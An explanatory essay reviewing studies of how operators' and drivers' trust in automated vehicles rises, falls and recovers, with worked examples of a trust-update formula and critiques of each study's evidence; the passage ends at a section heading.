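Lee and Moray used a similar simulated plant to study how trust changed and how people's control strategies changed with it. They added the operator's self-confidence to the explanation, which was also a subject of Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). People tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than themselves, and to take manual control when they trusted themselves more. An operator who rates the automation at seven out of ten and their own skill at eight will therefore tend to work manually, while one who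 rates the automation at five and their own skill at three will tend to leave it on.

Self-confidence probably also changes with experience, which could strengthen the loop. A driver who takes over at every van gets plenty of evidence about their own driving but hardly any about the vehicle's. If the takeovers go smoothly, the driver's self-confidence may rise while their trust stays the same, which makes another takeover more likely.

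### A simple rule for updating trust

A short formula is enough to show how trust might change with each event:

T(next) = T + a(x − T)

T is the operator's current trust, on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcome the operator has just seen, x, is 1 if the vehicle succeeded and 0 if it failed. The learning rate, a, sets how far trust moves towards that outcome.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.1 after a success and 0.4 after a failure, so failures count for more. An operator's trust starts at 0.50 and rises to about 0.70 after they see the vehicle pass five vans safely. If the vehicle then fails once, trust falls to about 0.42, which is lower than at the start. It takes seven more successes to bring trust back above 0.70.

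The rule also predicts where trust will settle. If a vehicle handles 90% of situations and the operator sees every outcome, trust will eventually fluctuate around the level at which the average gain equals the average loss:

0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − T) = 0.1 × 0.4 × T

This gives a T of about 0.69. If T stands for the operator's estimate of the chance of success, this operator will undertrust the vehicle however much experience they get. With the same learning rate for successes and failures, trust would settle around 0.90, the correct figure. Failures can be serious, but the operator can already allow for that when deciding how much risk to accept before taking over, and doesn't need to give failures extra weight when estimating the chance of success.

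A more serious flaw is that the formula doesn't account for how much evidence the operator already has. It subtracts 40% of the operator's trust after a failure, whether that failure follows five successes or five thousand. Someone who has supervised the same software for a year should normally react less to one failure than someone on their first day, unless the failure reveals a type of fault that could easily happen again.

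### Seven drives with one failure in the middle

Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, measured how trust falls and recovers over several drives. The 122 participants were psychology students who had been driving for less than four years on average. Each took seven simulated trips in an automated vehicle, with their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and completed a trust questionnaire after each one. Most trips lasted five or six minutes and contained about five potential hazards.

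At the end of the fourth trip, a construction zone blocked the lane. For about a third of the participants, the vehicle avoided it without help. For another third, it issued a takeover request about six seconds before it would have reached the obstacle. For the rest, it drove straight on with no warning.

Trust rose over the first three trips. It then fell in both groups whose vehicle didn't avoid the construction zone, but not in the group whose vehicle did. Trust partly recovered over the last three trips, which were error-free, but rose very little after the fifth trip.

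The update rule produces roughly this pattern if a success means a whole trip without errors, since three such trips wouldn't be enough for a full recovery in the worked example either. But if a success means one hazard handled well, the participants saw about 15 successes after the failure, and the rule predicts that their trust would have recovered completely. So a rule that fits the fall in trust may still predict much too fast a recovery.

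Mishler expected the silent failure to reduce trust more than the takeover request, but the difference wasn't significant. This is surprising, because a vehicle should ask for help in good time when it reaches its limits. Participants who received the request still seem to have counted it against the vehicle, even though 98% of them avoided a crash, compared with 38% of those who got no warning. With about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference in trust, but it doesn't support the idea that a timely request protects trust.

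In the paper's abstract, Mishler interprets the rise in trust over the first three trips as proper calibration. But those trips didn't test whether that trust matched what the vehicle could do. Right after three good trips, 62% of the silent-failure group crashed. They may have crashed because they trusted the vehicle too much, although some inexperienced drivers might have crashed anyway with so little time to react.

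Mishler also compared daytime and night-time driving, assuming that driving at night would seem harder. Participants didn't find it harder, and the lighting didn't significantly affect their trust. They rated the difficulty of a trip mainly by how well the automation had performed.

### Watching the vehicle without being able to take over

Mishler's participants could take over, so what they saw depended partly on what they did. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception and System Performance* by showing 70 volunteers two videos of real autonomous vehicles. In one, the vehicle drove smoothly throughout. In the other, it couldn't get through a construction zone, received incorrect guidance from its remote support team and didn't clearly explain what was wrong.

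Before these recordings, a third of the volunteers had received information that emphasised the risks of autonomous vehicles, another third had received information about their safety benefits, and the rest had received neither. At first, people who had heard about the risks reported less trust than the others, and those who had heard about the benefits reported more.

The difference more or less disappeared after people watched the vehicle drive. On a seven-point scale, average trust was between 3.2 and 3.5 in all three groups after the recording with errors, and between 5.1 and 5.4 after the one without. The earlier information had no significant effect on these ratings. With only about 23 people in each group, the study may have missed a small effect, but the vehicle's behaviour clearly mattered far more.

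The volunteers also rated how strongly they felt each of 19 emotions. Mediation analyses, which estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, attributed about 47% of the effect of performance on trust to feelings of confidence, about 18% to anxiety, and about 11% to hostility. These percentages can't be added together because they come from separate analyses.

The analysis behind the 47% can't show that making people feel more confident would make them trust the vehicle more. The confidence scale included the words "confident" and "secure", and people rated these feelings at the same time as their trust. Saying that you feel secure in a vehicle is close to saying that you trust it. Even if raising confidence did raise trust, a developer should want test drivers to feel confident only where the vehicle's performance justifies it.

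### Two models that predict takeovers

The update rule describes how trust changes but not when the operator takes over. Researchers have fitted more complete models to data. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, wanted a vehicle to choose its route partly by how its occupant's trust was likely to change. To build the model, they showed 100 online volunteers nine simulated incidents each, three with a pedestrian, three with an obstacle and three with an oncoming truck.

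In each case, the volunteers watched the vehicle approach the incident and said whether they would take over. If they said no, they saw the automation deal with it. If they said yes, they saw someone drive manually. They then rated their trust again. The automation always succeeded when they let it continue, but they didn't know that it always would.

Sheng and colleagues assume that, apart from random variation, the next level of trust is αT + β. They estimate α and β separately for each type of incident, with and without a takeover. The update rule has the same form, with α = 1 − a and β = ax. The volunteers never saw a failure, however, so the data can't show how much one would reduce trust.

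Trust tended to rise after people left the vehicle in control, and to stay the same or fall after they took over. Sheng and colleagues compared two models of the takeover decision, one using only the type of incident and the other also using the person's trust. The model with trust fitted the data better, with a log-likelihood of −359 compared with −447. If both figures cover all 900 decisions, the model with trust gave the choices people actually made an average probability of about 67%, compared with about 61% for the other model.

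This improvement is real but modest. It doesn't show how well the model would predict new people's decisions, because both scores come from the data used to build the models. It also doesn't show that changes in trust cause takeovers, since some people may take over a lot and give low ratings throughout.

The model also fits a later experiment poorly. Sheng and colleagues calculate the chance of a takeover from how good a success would be and how bad a failure would be. With the values they chose for the oncoming truck, the takeover probability is never below about 27%, even for someone with complete trust. In the later experiment, 22 people drove a simulator past such a truck and none took over. If each had a 27% chance of taking over, that result would occur in about one in a thousand experiments.

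The simulator experiment compared two routes, with 11 people on each. The route chosen with trust in mind began with the truck and ended with the pedestrian, while the other began with the pedestrian. People took over less often on the trust-based route and generally rated it more favourably. However, their trust fell towards the end, when the vehicle had to get around an obstacle and then stop for the pedestrian. The vehicle handled both properly, so the update rule would have predicted a rise. A tense encounter can evidently lower trust even when the vehicle does nothing wrong.

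In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance during Automated Driving*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) fitted a separate model to each of 16 drivers, using data from one simulated drive through a city with several construction zones. The drivers could freely switch the automation on and off. The simulation paused at some intersections, and they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload.

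The model has 12 parameters for each driver. Nine describe how trust, perceived risk and workload change from second to second, depending on whether the vehicle is in a construction zone. The other three are thresholds. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust or workload is above its threshold or perceived risk is below its threshold. For most drivers, trust, perceived risk or both explained the changes in reliance. In the models that fitted well, trust typically changed slowest and perceived risk fastest.

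The model correctly predicted whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. However, high accuracy is easy to achieve for drivers who rarely switch. For two of the 13, the model scored 100% without using any of its thresholds, because it predicted that they would never switch and they never did.

Jeevanandam and Jain also ran a harder test, in which they fitted the model to the first half of a drive and used it to predict the second. They did this for the seven drivers whose full drives the model had fitted best. Accuracy exceeded 80% for four of them, and the model correctly predicted all three of one driver's takeovers. For the other three drivers, accuracy was 67%, 41% and 36%, the last two worse than a coin toss. Accuracy would probably be lower for the drivers left out of the test, because the model had fitted their full drives less well.

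Jeevanandam and Jain's model also leaves out the effect of takeovers on trust. For simplicity, they assume that trust changes in the same way whether the automation is on or off, but they plan to relax this assumption. The automation in their experiment never failed, so the experiment couldn't show how failures affect trust either. Sheng and colleagues' model does allow takeovers to affect trust, but it was trained on data from people watching videos at a computer. Neither model is ready to predict when a test driver will take over.

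### Believers, oscillators and disbelievers

People react differently to the same vehicle. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley say it is hard to predict who will use automation, partly because individuals differ widely. Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) tried to sort these differences into types in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*.

One study used data from 70 students in a Level 3 driving simulator, who played Tetris while the automation drove. Each student met eight situations that could call for a takeover, and for some students half of these were false alarms or dangers that the vehicle missed. The students rated their trust every 25 seconds. An algorithm then divided them into three groups using 48 measures, including these ratings, their personality and emotions, and their attitudes towards automation before the drive.

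| Profile | Students | General tendency to trust | Trust before the drive | Trust during the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 31 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Oscillators | 23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Disbelievers | 16 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The figures are averages on a scale from 0 to 1. Believers began with moderate trust, which tended to rise. Oscillators began with the highest trust, but it went up and down with their latest experience. Disbelievers began with low trust, which stayed low or fell even when the vehicle performed properly.

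The profiles could reflect different learning rates in the update rule. The study didn't estimate these rates, but an example with invented ones shows how people can reach quite different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose three drivers start with trust at 0.50 and each see two successes, a failure and two more successes. A believer who learns at a rate of 0.2 from successes and 0.1 from failures finishes at 0.75. An oscillator with a rate of 0.4 for both drops to 0.49 after the failure and finishes at 0.82. A disbeliever with a rate of 0.05 for successes and 0.4 for failures finishes at 0.39.

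The profiles may partly reflect which version of the automation a student drove, so they shouldn't be treated as fixed personality types. The version was one of the measures used to form the groups, and by itself it predicted the profile correctly in 60% of cases. Some believers may just have had a better vehicle. The evidence that personality matters is weak. The study reports that the profiles differed significantly in agreeableness, with a p-value of 0.033, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09.

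The study also reports that a second algorithm could predict the profiles with about 90% accuracy. But this algorithm used the same measures that had defined the profiles. Its accuracy shows that the groups are fairly distinct within this sample, but a company might still be unable to identify an oscillator before their first shift, especially as some of the most useful measures were emotions that the students reported after driving.

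Test drivers may not divide up in the same way, because they chose the job and training removes some of them. A developer could still check whether some of its drivers react much more strongly than others to a single failure, since a team average would hide this.

### What a takeover prevents the operator from learning

After many takeovers, there is no outcome x to use in the update rule. The operator knows that nothing went wrong while they were driving, but not what the vehicle would have done had they not taken over. Most of the Chinese test drivers were in this position.

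A small difference in initial trust can become a large one if operators take over when their trust is low. Suppose two operators supervise identical vehicles that would get past every van safely, and each operator takes over near a van whenever their trust is below 0.60. The first operator starts at 0.65, lets the vehicle proceed and sees it succeed. After 20 vans, with the same learning rates as in the first worked example, this operator's trust has risen to 0.96. The second starts at 0.55 and takes over, so they have no outcome to learn from and their trust doesn't change. After 20 vans, they have made 20 needless takeovers and their trust is still 0.55.

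A failure can leave the first operator stuck as well. If the vehicle makes one mistake at the next van, their trust drops from 0.96 to 0.57. They then take over at every van, so they don't get the evidence that could restore their trust. With these numbers, any failure has this effect, no matter how many successes came before it.

An operator's own takeovers may even lower their trust. Operators can easily remember a takeover as a time when the vehicle needed help, which amounts to entering x = 0 for an outcome that nobody saw. Three needless takeovers remembered this way would reduce the second operator's trust from 0.55 to 0.12. Sheng and colleagues' volunteers may have done something similar, since their trust tended to stay flat or fall after they chose to take over, although the automation never failed. They may instead have given lower trust ratings to be consistent with having just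 said they would take over.

Real operators can usually learn more about the vehicle than the one in this example. They see how it approaches the van before they take over, and they see more if they take over later. They also learn from colleagues and from similar situations in which they didn't take over. If the vehicle is already steering towards the cyclist when they intervene, they can reasonably count that as a failure.

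Undertrust is harder to correct than overtrust. An operator who trusts the vehicle too much will leave it in control and eventually see it fail, possibly in a collision. One who trusts it too little can take over for months without seeing any sign that they are wrong, because each takeover ends safely and can easily seem to have been a good decision.

Takeovers also limit what operators with calibrated trust can learn about the vehicle. Because hitting a cyclist would do so much harm, even a driver who is 99% confident in the vehicle may be right to take over beside one. That driver will see the vehicle handle many plastic cones but very few cyclists, and so will know least about how it performs in the situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

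Overtrust can arise in the same way, if the operator judges the vehicle only by the situations in which they didn't take over. Suppose a vehicle faces 80 easy situations and 20 hard ones, and can handle all of the easy ones but only half of the hard ones. An operator who takes over in every hard situation sees 80 successes and no failures, even though the vehicle would have failed ten times without them. This does no harm as long as the operator keeps taking over in the hard situations, but it becomes dangerous if they conclude that the vehicle no longer needs so much help.

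A driver who always takes over early never learns whether the vehicle would have coped. One remedy is to replay what the vehicle would have done. Another is to let it proceed where a mistake would do little harm, such as on a closed track. One test driver got this kind of evidence by breaking the rules and letting the car behave strangely on an empty road. It would be better for companies to plan such tests than to leave them to drivers acting on their own. Even then, success on an empty road is only weak evidence that the vehicle can handle traffic.

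### Whether more control leads to more trust

If people distrust a vehicle partly because they feel helpless in it, giving them more control might make them trust it more. Avgousti (2025), in *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, examined this with 36 volunteers, who used virtual-reality headsets to ride in a simulated Level 5 vehicle. Such a vehicle would normally have no controls for its occupants.

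Avgousti gave participants two buttons. They could press "Inform" to tell the vehicle to be more cautious, which usually made it slow down. Pressing "Intervene" let them override its decision, making it stop if it was moving or carry on if it was stopping. Either way, the vehicle went back to its normal behaviour after seven seconds.

Everyone took three rides in the same order. On the first, they had no buttons. On the second, they had the buttons and were encouraged to try them often. On the third, they kept the buttons and also received explanations of what the vehicle was doing, which half the participants heard and the other half read.

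Participants who liked the buttons reported significantly more trust than those with mixed, negative or neutral opinions. They also pressed the buttons less often, but that difference wasn't significant. Trust was slightly higher after spoken explanations than after written ones, but this difference wasn't significant either. People's trust wasn't significantly related to how often they pressed the buttons in either group.

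Avgousti concludes that even minimal, optional controls can foster trust. The experiment can't establish this, because participants rated their trust in the vehicle only after the third ride, when all of them had buttons, so there is no rating from the ride without buttons for comparison. The one significant result about the buttons compares people who liked them with people who didn't, but trusting the vehicle and enjoying the ride could easily have led people to like the buttons. People who said before the experiment that they were comfortable with automation also trusted the vehicle more and intervened less, so existing attitudes probably explain some of the pattern.

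The participants did prefer having control. Most ranked the third ride as the most comfortable, and they generally ranked both rides with buttons above the one without. But everyone took the rides in the same order, so the rankings may just reflect participants getting used to the simulator. People can also value a button because they don't trust the vehicle.

Test drivers already have full control, so having a button is unlikely to change much for them. A control like "Inform" could still help by letting them slow the vehicle without switching off the automation. The driver would gain some time and still see whether the vehicle goes around the cyclist. This would preserve some of the evidence that would be lost in a takeover, although a vehicle that passes safely at 15 km/h might not have done so at 40 km/h.

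## The case that trust forms within hours

Several studies suggest that people can come to trust a new vehicle within hours. First-time users of automated driving usually report more trust over their first few trips, and most of the increase comes early. Researchers have seen this with cruise control on public roads, a Level 3 car in commuter traffic and a slow driverless pod. Trust ratings can also recover within minutes of a near miss. If test drivers respond the same way, a company that gives them months to get used to a new vehicle is giving them far more time than they need.

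For this argument to hold, a driver's expectations must settle quickly and at about the right level, but the driver need not know every fault by the end of the first day. There is much more evidence about how fast trust settles than about whether it settles at the right level, and almost none of this evidence comes from trained operators.

### Ten drives with adaptive cruise control

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. The drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their trust rose over the first five sessions and then held steady at a fairly high level for the remaining five. By the end of the fifth session, each had driven 185 km in about 3.5 hours.

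Trust followed what psychologists call the power law of learning, in which each extra session adds less than the one before. In its simplest form, the trust rating after session n is

T(n) = T(1) × n^b,

where b sets how steeply trust rises. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver's rating is 5.0 out of 7 after the first session and that b is 0.1. The rating will be about 5.9 after the fifth session and 6.3 after the tenth, so two-thirds of the rise comes in the first half of the study.

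A power curve like this one never goes completely flat. Each doubling of the number of sessions raises this driver's rating by about 7%, whether from one session to two or from five to ten. The formula can't hold forever, since it would put the rating above the top of the scale by session 29. When such a curve seems to have levelled off, the later gains may be too small to detect in 15 people.

Drivers changed how they used the system as well as what they thought of it. In *Use of adaptive cruise control functions on motorways and urban roads*, another on-road study, 15 participants drove the same course nine times. Experience significantly affected how much they used the cruise control and how often they chose the shortest following distance on urban roads.

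The 3.5-hour figure is a poor estimate for a test driver. Adaptive cruise control handles only speed and following distance, and a driver can watch it do both many times in one trip. A driver has far more behaviour to learn in a vehicle that also steers, changes lanes and passes cyclists. Test drivers also bring experience of other automated vehicles, which could speed up their learning or give them the wrong expectations. According to *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), many studies of adaptive cruise control had recruited only people who had never used it, so researchers knew little about experienced users.

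Beggiato and colleagues also found that drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered. For example, a driver who reads that the system can miss a stationary vehicle, but never comes across one, might stop expecting the problem by the tenth drive. The driver's trust would look stable even as their knowledge of the system's limitations got worse. The researchers recommend reminding users of the limitations periodically.

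The drivers' trust may have risen smoothly because the manual had warned them what to expect. Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, includes a simulator experiment on this point. Three groups of 17 people drove 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks, all with the same cruise control. Trust grew steadily in the group that had read an accurate description of the system. In the group that had also read about problems that never occurred, trust started lower but grew in the same way. In the third group, which had read an idealised description that left out the system's real problems, trust fell steadily and didn't recover.

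It is reasonable to expect an accurate description of a car already on sale, but nobody can write a complete one for a vehicle under development, because finding its limits is part of the test drivers' job. They are bound to meet some problems they weren't warned about, as the group given the idealised description did.

### Hours of use and time on the calendar

The same on-road study could support the claim that trust takes 3.5 hours to develop or that it takes about a month. If the ten drives were evenly spaced, the fifth came nearly four weeks after the first. A test driver who supervises a vehicle for four hours a day would reach 3.5 hours on the first day. But no one in Beggiato and colleagues' study did five sessions in a day, so the results can't show whether the gaps between drives affected how trust developed.

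Hunter, Konishi and colleagues, in *The Interaction Gap*, studied how trust changes between drives. They point out that Beggiato and colleagues measured trust only after each session, so drivers could have lost some trust between sessions and regained it each time. In Hunter and colleagues' own experiment, 25 volunteers supervised a simulated Level 2 car for about 45 minutes and came back a week later. Trust rose during the first session for 17 of them, 12 of whom came back with less trust than they had left with. It fell for seven, six of whom came back with more.

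The change in trust during the first session and the change over the following week had a correlation of −0.57. Hunter and colleagues interpret this as people forgetting some of the trust or distrust they had gained. Some of the correlation could be noise, because both calculations use the last rating of the first session. If a volunteer gives an unusually high rating at that moment, their trust will seem to rise during the session and fall afterwards. If nobody's trust had changed and every rating varied randomly by the same amount, the expected correlation would be −0.5. Each rating averaged 12 questions, which should reduce the noise, so some forgetting is still plausible.

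Hunter and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Hartwich and colleagues, in which the automation never made a mistake and trust didn't change significantly over an eight-week gap. A test driver whose vehicle does make mistakes might need an hour or two to readjust after a fortnight's holiday, even if the software hasn't changed.

In the AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers’ Mental Models*, drivers who began with little knowledge of driver-assistance technology didn't understand it better after six months, and some understood it less well. This helps the case that trust forms within hours, because it suggests that what people experience matters more than how long they have had the vehicle. It doesn't show that those drivers would have learned any more in a few hours.

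### The first minutes in a Level 3 car

*Acceptance and Trust* (Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues, 2023) reports the quickest rise in trust on a public road. The 30 participants used Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature that Mercedes-Benz had already released in Germany. The feature could drive at up to 60 km/h on motorways when following another vehicle and outside roadworks. None of the participants had used a Level 3 feature before. They watched a two-minute video about Drive Pilot, then filled in a trust questionnaire before and after the drive.

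Mean trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 on a seven-point scale, and mean mistrust fell from 2.55 to 2.03. The rise in trust was more than half of the largest rise the scale allowed. Participants switched the system on about five times each, and it stayed on for an average of 3.2 minutes. The rise therefore took about a quarter of an hour of automated driving for a typical participant if that average is per activation, or about three minutes if it is per person.

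The participants had seen the system only in a video when they first rated it, so that rating was largely a guess, and it isn't surprising that a smooth drive changed it a lot. The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise might have come from getting used to an unfamiliar electric car or from completing the same questionnaire twice. The participants were also mostly comfortable with technology already. Their ratings of how safe the system felt rose only from 4.43 to 4.70, which wasn't significant.

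Nine participants said afterwards that they couldn't turn away from the driving because they felt they had to monitor the car, though they expected this to change with practice. Since a Level 3 car allows drivers to look away, their need to monitor it suggests that they didn't yet fully trust it. For a test driver, however, monitoring the car is part of the job.

Other participants became too relaxed. Two tried to change their seating position while the car was driving, which could have slowed a takeover. Some later let go of the steering wheel when only the car's Level 2 assistance was on, and the car had to warn them to hold it again. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues couldn't tell whether these drivers overestimated the Level 2 system or confused it with Drive Pilot. A test driver who moves between vehicles with different rules could make either mistake.

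Drive Pilot was a finished, officially approved product that worked only in slow motorway traffic. High trust after a short drive may well have been justified there, but the researchers didn't test whether participants could tell when the system would reach its limits. Participants often couldn't work out why it had switched itself off or refused to start. Someone testing an unfinished vehicle in a city would need to understand the reasons much sooner.

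### Short rides and a near miss

Proctor (2023), in *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles*, reports five small trials that Jaguar Land Rover ran between 2016 and 2018. Participants rode alone in a driverless pod at a test facility, at no more than about 10 km/h, and rated their trust after every trip. The pod followed a programmed path so that everyone had the same experience. Participants were passengers whose only control was an emergency stop button.

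In the first trial, 20 people took eight trips of about four minutes each, and their trust rose steadily. In the second, six people took 24 such trips over three days. Their trust rose fastest at the beginning of the first day but was still rising at the end of the third, after more than an hour and a half of riding. So even for a pod moving at jogging pace, it is hard to name a point at which trust has formed, though six people are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

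Two of the trials included a near miss. The pod drove towards a fabric sheet that looked like a solid wall, made a planned, abrupt stop about 15 cm away and lost power five seconds later. One group of 25 had the near miss on the fifth of nine trips. Their trust fell sharply, but two trips later it was higher than just before the near miss. Another 25 people had the near miss on their first trip. Their trust fell by about the same amount but took six or seven more trips to return to its original level. After nine trips, both groups reported the same level of trust.

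These results don't fit the simple rule for updating trust. With the learning rates used earlier (0.1 after a success and 0.4 after a failure) and trust starting at 0.50, the rule predicts that people need six good trips to recover from a near miss on the fifth trip, but only four to recover from one on the first. The participants needed fewer trips to recover from the later near miss. Proctor suggests that people who had had several good trips may have seen the near miss as a momentary glitch, whereas people on their first trip had nothing to compare it with.

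Sixteen minutes of good experience may be enough to make trust fairly robust, which supports the case that trust forms within hours. A company could use this by giving new test drivers easy routes first. But that trust would be based on easy routes, and it might lead drivers to dismiss an early sign of a serious fault as a glitch.

In Proctor's last trial, one group of 20 people took eight four-minute trips and another group of 20 took four eight-minute trips, so everyone spent 32 minutes in the pod. The group with more, shorter trips reported consistently higher trust, and Proctor concludes that the number of trips matters more than their length.

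The trial provides only weak support for that conclusion. Trust rose by about the same amount in both groups, and the gap between them was there throughout. This would also happen if one group had been more trusting from the start. Proctor doesn't report a rating from before the first trip or any statistical tests, and cautions that trials of this size need repeating with many more people.

The idea is still worth testing with operators. On a four-minute loop with one difficult junction, a driver can see how the vehicle handles that junction 15 times an hour, while an hour on the motorway may include no difficult junctions. The Oxfordshire bus operators, who passed the same junctions several times an hour, learned where their vehicle was likely to brake hard. The pod trials can't show whether their passengers learned anything comparable, because nobody asked the passengers to predict what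 the pod would do.

### Soldiers and robotic combat vehicles

The soldiers in a US Army experiment had more training than any of these volunteers and a much more demanding job. The experiment ran at Fort Carson, Colorado, from mid-June to mid-August 2020 (Derryberry, 2020, *U.S. Army GVSC and NGCV CFT conducting Robotic Combat Vehicle Soldier Operational Experiment*). Soldiers sat in modified armoured vehicles and remotely controlled four robotic vehicles that carried weapons and had some ability to drive themselves. They had two weeks of training and a week of live fire (Breaking Defense, 2020).

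The soldiers learned the controls quickly. The vehicles used a controller based on the Xbox's, and a project leader told DVIDS, the US military's media service, that anyone who could play *Mario Kart* could drive one. The general in charge said the soldiers had learned in days what he had expected to take weeks, according to DVIDS's *Fort Carson Soldiers Complete Phase I of Next Generation Combat Vehicle Testing* (2020).

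Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, measured performance and trust. Eight soldiers served as operators and gunners in four crews, which fired at targets in seven engagements. The qualifying score was 70 out of 100.

| Crew | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 689 |
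| 6 | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 685 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| 7 | 0 | 5 | 94 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 299 |

(Brewer and colleagues print crew 3's total as 684, but its scores add up to 689.)

The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 cases. Crew 7, the least experienced, had four of the five failures because it was slow to find and hit its targets. The average score rose from 50 in the first engagement to 100 in the fifth and sixth, then fell to 75 in the last. This may show some learning, but the engagements differed, so the later ones could have been easier.

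Trust remained low despite these scores. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the robotic vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average, and gunners rated it at 3.50. Their ratings of the vehicles' autonomous capability were 1.43 and 2.00, respectively. Operators' trust in the cameras and other systems that showed them the vehicle's surroundings averaged only 26 out of 100. In discussions afterwards, the soldiers raised concerns about safety and reliability. Brewer and colleagues found that the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training.

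The trial counts against the idea that a few weeks of hands-on use reliably produces trust. It also shows why a company shouldn't treat skill with the controls as evidence of trust. A crew can score 100 in an engagement while driving the robot by hand the whole time. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the automation worked or how much anyone relied on it.

But the soldiers' low trust may have been well calibrated. Many features were still in development, the displays had technical problems, and the vehicles had a speed limit when driving themselves. Four years later, the Army still didn't expect early versions to have much autonomy, and Breaking Defense (2024) reported that these versions would probably need more soldiers to operate them than the Army had thought months before. If the soldiers had worked out within days that the automation wasn't ready, that would support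 the view that good judgement forms quickly. But Brewer and colleagues don't report how trust changed from day to day, so we can't tell whether this happened.

The gunners' low opinion of the self-driving is odd, because they didn't use it. Brewer and colleagues suggest the gunners may have picked up the operators' opinion. Something similar could easily happen to a new test driver who spends the first week beside a sceptical colleague. The new driver's trust rating would then reflect the colleague's experience more than the driver's own.

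### Drivers who take longer to settle

Average ratings can hide people who need much more time than others. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues asked 20 drivers to rate their comfort 18 times in a high-fidelity simulator. The drivers took a seven-minute practice drive and two half-hour drives, and answered trivia questions on a tablet while the automation drove.

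Drivers' comfort followed three patterns. Some were comfortable from the start and stayed that way. Others began less comfortable, improved over the first few ratings and then levelled off. In a third group, comfort was still gradually rising in the final drive. Age, gender and the order of the drives didn't explain the differences.

The slow group is a reason not to give every new operator the same few hours of familiarisation, but it is only weak evidence against the general claim that trust forms within hours. The experiment included just 67 minutes of driving, so drivers who were still becoming more comfortable at the end might have settled within another hour or only after many more.

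Schwarz and colleagues also varied how capable the automation was. In one half-hour drive it handled most events by itself, and in the other it issued a takeover request every time. Drivers' comfort ratings after the two drives didn't differ significantly, though with 20 people the study could have missed a real difference. But if comfort grows at much the same rate whether or not the vehicle can handle most events, a rise in comfort isn't evidence of calibrated trust. Comfort is also an imperfect measure of trust, because a driver may feel at ease simply because the vehicle always issues takeover requests in time.

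The same drivers took about four seconds on average to take control after most takeover requests, but they often needed more than 20 seconds to return their full attention to the road. Test drivers shouldn't have this delay, because they aren't allowed to do distracting tasks such as trivia quizzes while working.

### When ratings adjust faster than decisions

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) reports some of the fastest changes in trust and a finding that seems to cast doubt on them. In the study, 42 students watched videos of a simulated Level 3 vehicle. Half first watched ten videos in which it always succeeded, to make them overtrust it, and the other half watched ten in which it always failed, to make them undertrust it. All of them then watched 20 more, in which the vehicle succeeded 95%,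 80% or 70% of the time. Each student did this three times, once for each success rate, with two days between sessions.

Partway through each video, before its outcome was clear, the students said whether they would take over. They then saw what happened and could change their answer. After each of the last 20 videos, they also rated their trust on six questions about that situation.

Students who had just seen ten failures gave average ratings below 2 out of 7, but after one more video their averages rose to between 3.3 and 3.9. Ayoub and colleagues judge that these students had calibrated their trust by about the fourth video, and that students who had seen ten successes needed only about two. After that, both groups rated the more accurate vehicle higher, and the two groups' overall ratings didn't differ significantly.

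Their decisions about taking over still depended on the first ten videos. Students who started with successes more often gave a first answer that matched how the vehicle then performed. Those who started with failures more often changed their answer after seeing the outcome. The vehicle's accuracy had no significant effect on either measure. An operator could therefore report well-adjusted trust within minutes and still decide whether to take over as if the vehicle were much better or worse than it is.

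However, the matching score isn't a pure measure of trust. The vehicle usually succeeded, so the group that had started with successes could have scored higher just by leaving it alone more often.

The ratings are even less convincing as evidence of learning. Students gave them after seeing the outcome, and one of the questions was whether the vehicle had reacted appropriately. Students will give a lower answer after watching it hit a parked truck than after watching it change lanes safely, so the more accurate vehicle will have a higher average over 20 videos even if the students have learned nothing about what it will do next. When the question was simply whether they trusted the automation in that situation, the first ten videos still made a significant difference.

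The 20 videos lasted less than nine minutes in total, and the students watched them on a computer, at no risk to themselves, so the study doesn't show that decisions take months to catch up. Test drivers who sit through a day of real manoeuvres might well correct a bad first impression. To find out, their company would have to record what they expect before each manoeuvre, because a rating given afterwards mostly reflects what the vehicle has just done.

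## The case that well-founded trust takes months

The main reason to think that well-founded trust takes months is that an operator can finish the first day in a new vehicle trusting it a good deal without having seen it make a serious mistake. This is consistent with the finding that trust ratings tend to level off within hours, because a rating can settle long before the operator has seen anything that would justify it. A driver who has watched the vehicle pass 30 vans without trouble knows something about how it handles ordinary vans, but almost nothing about the one cyclist in several hundred that the vehicle fails to detect.

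### How long it takes to see a serious failure

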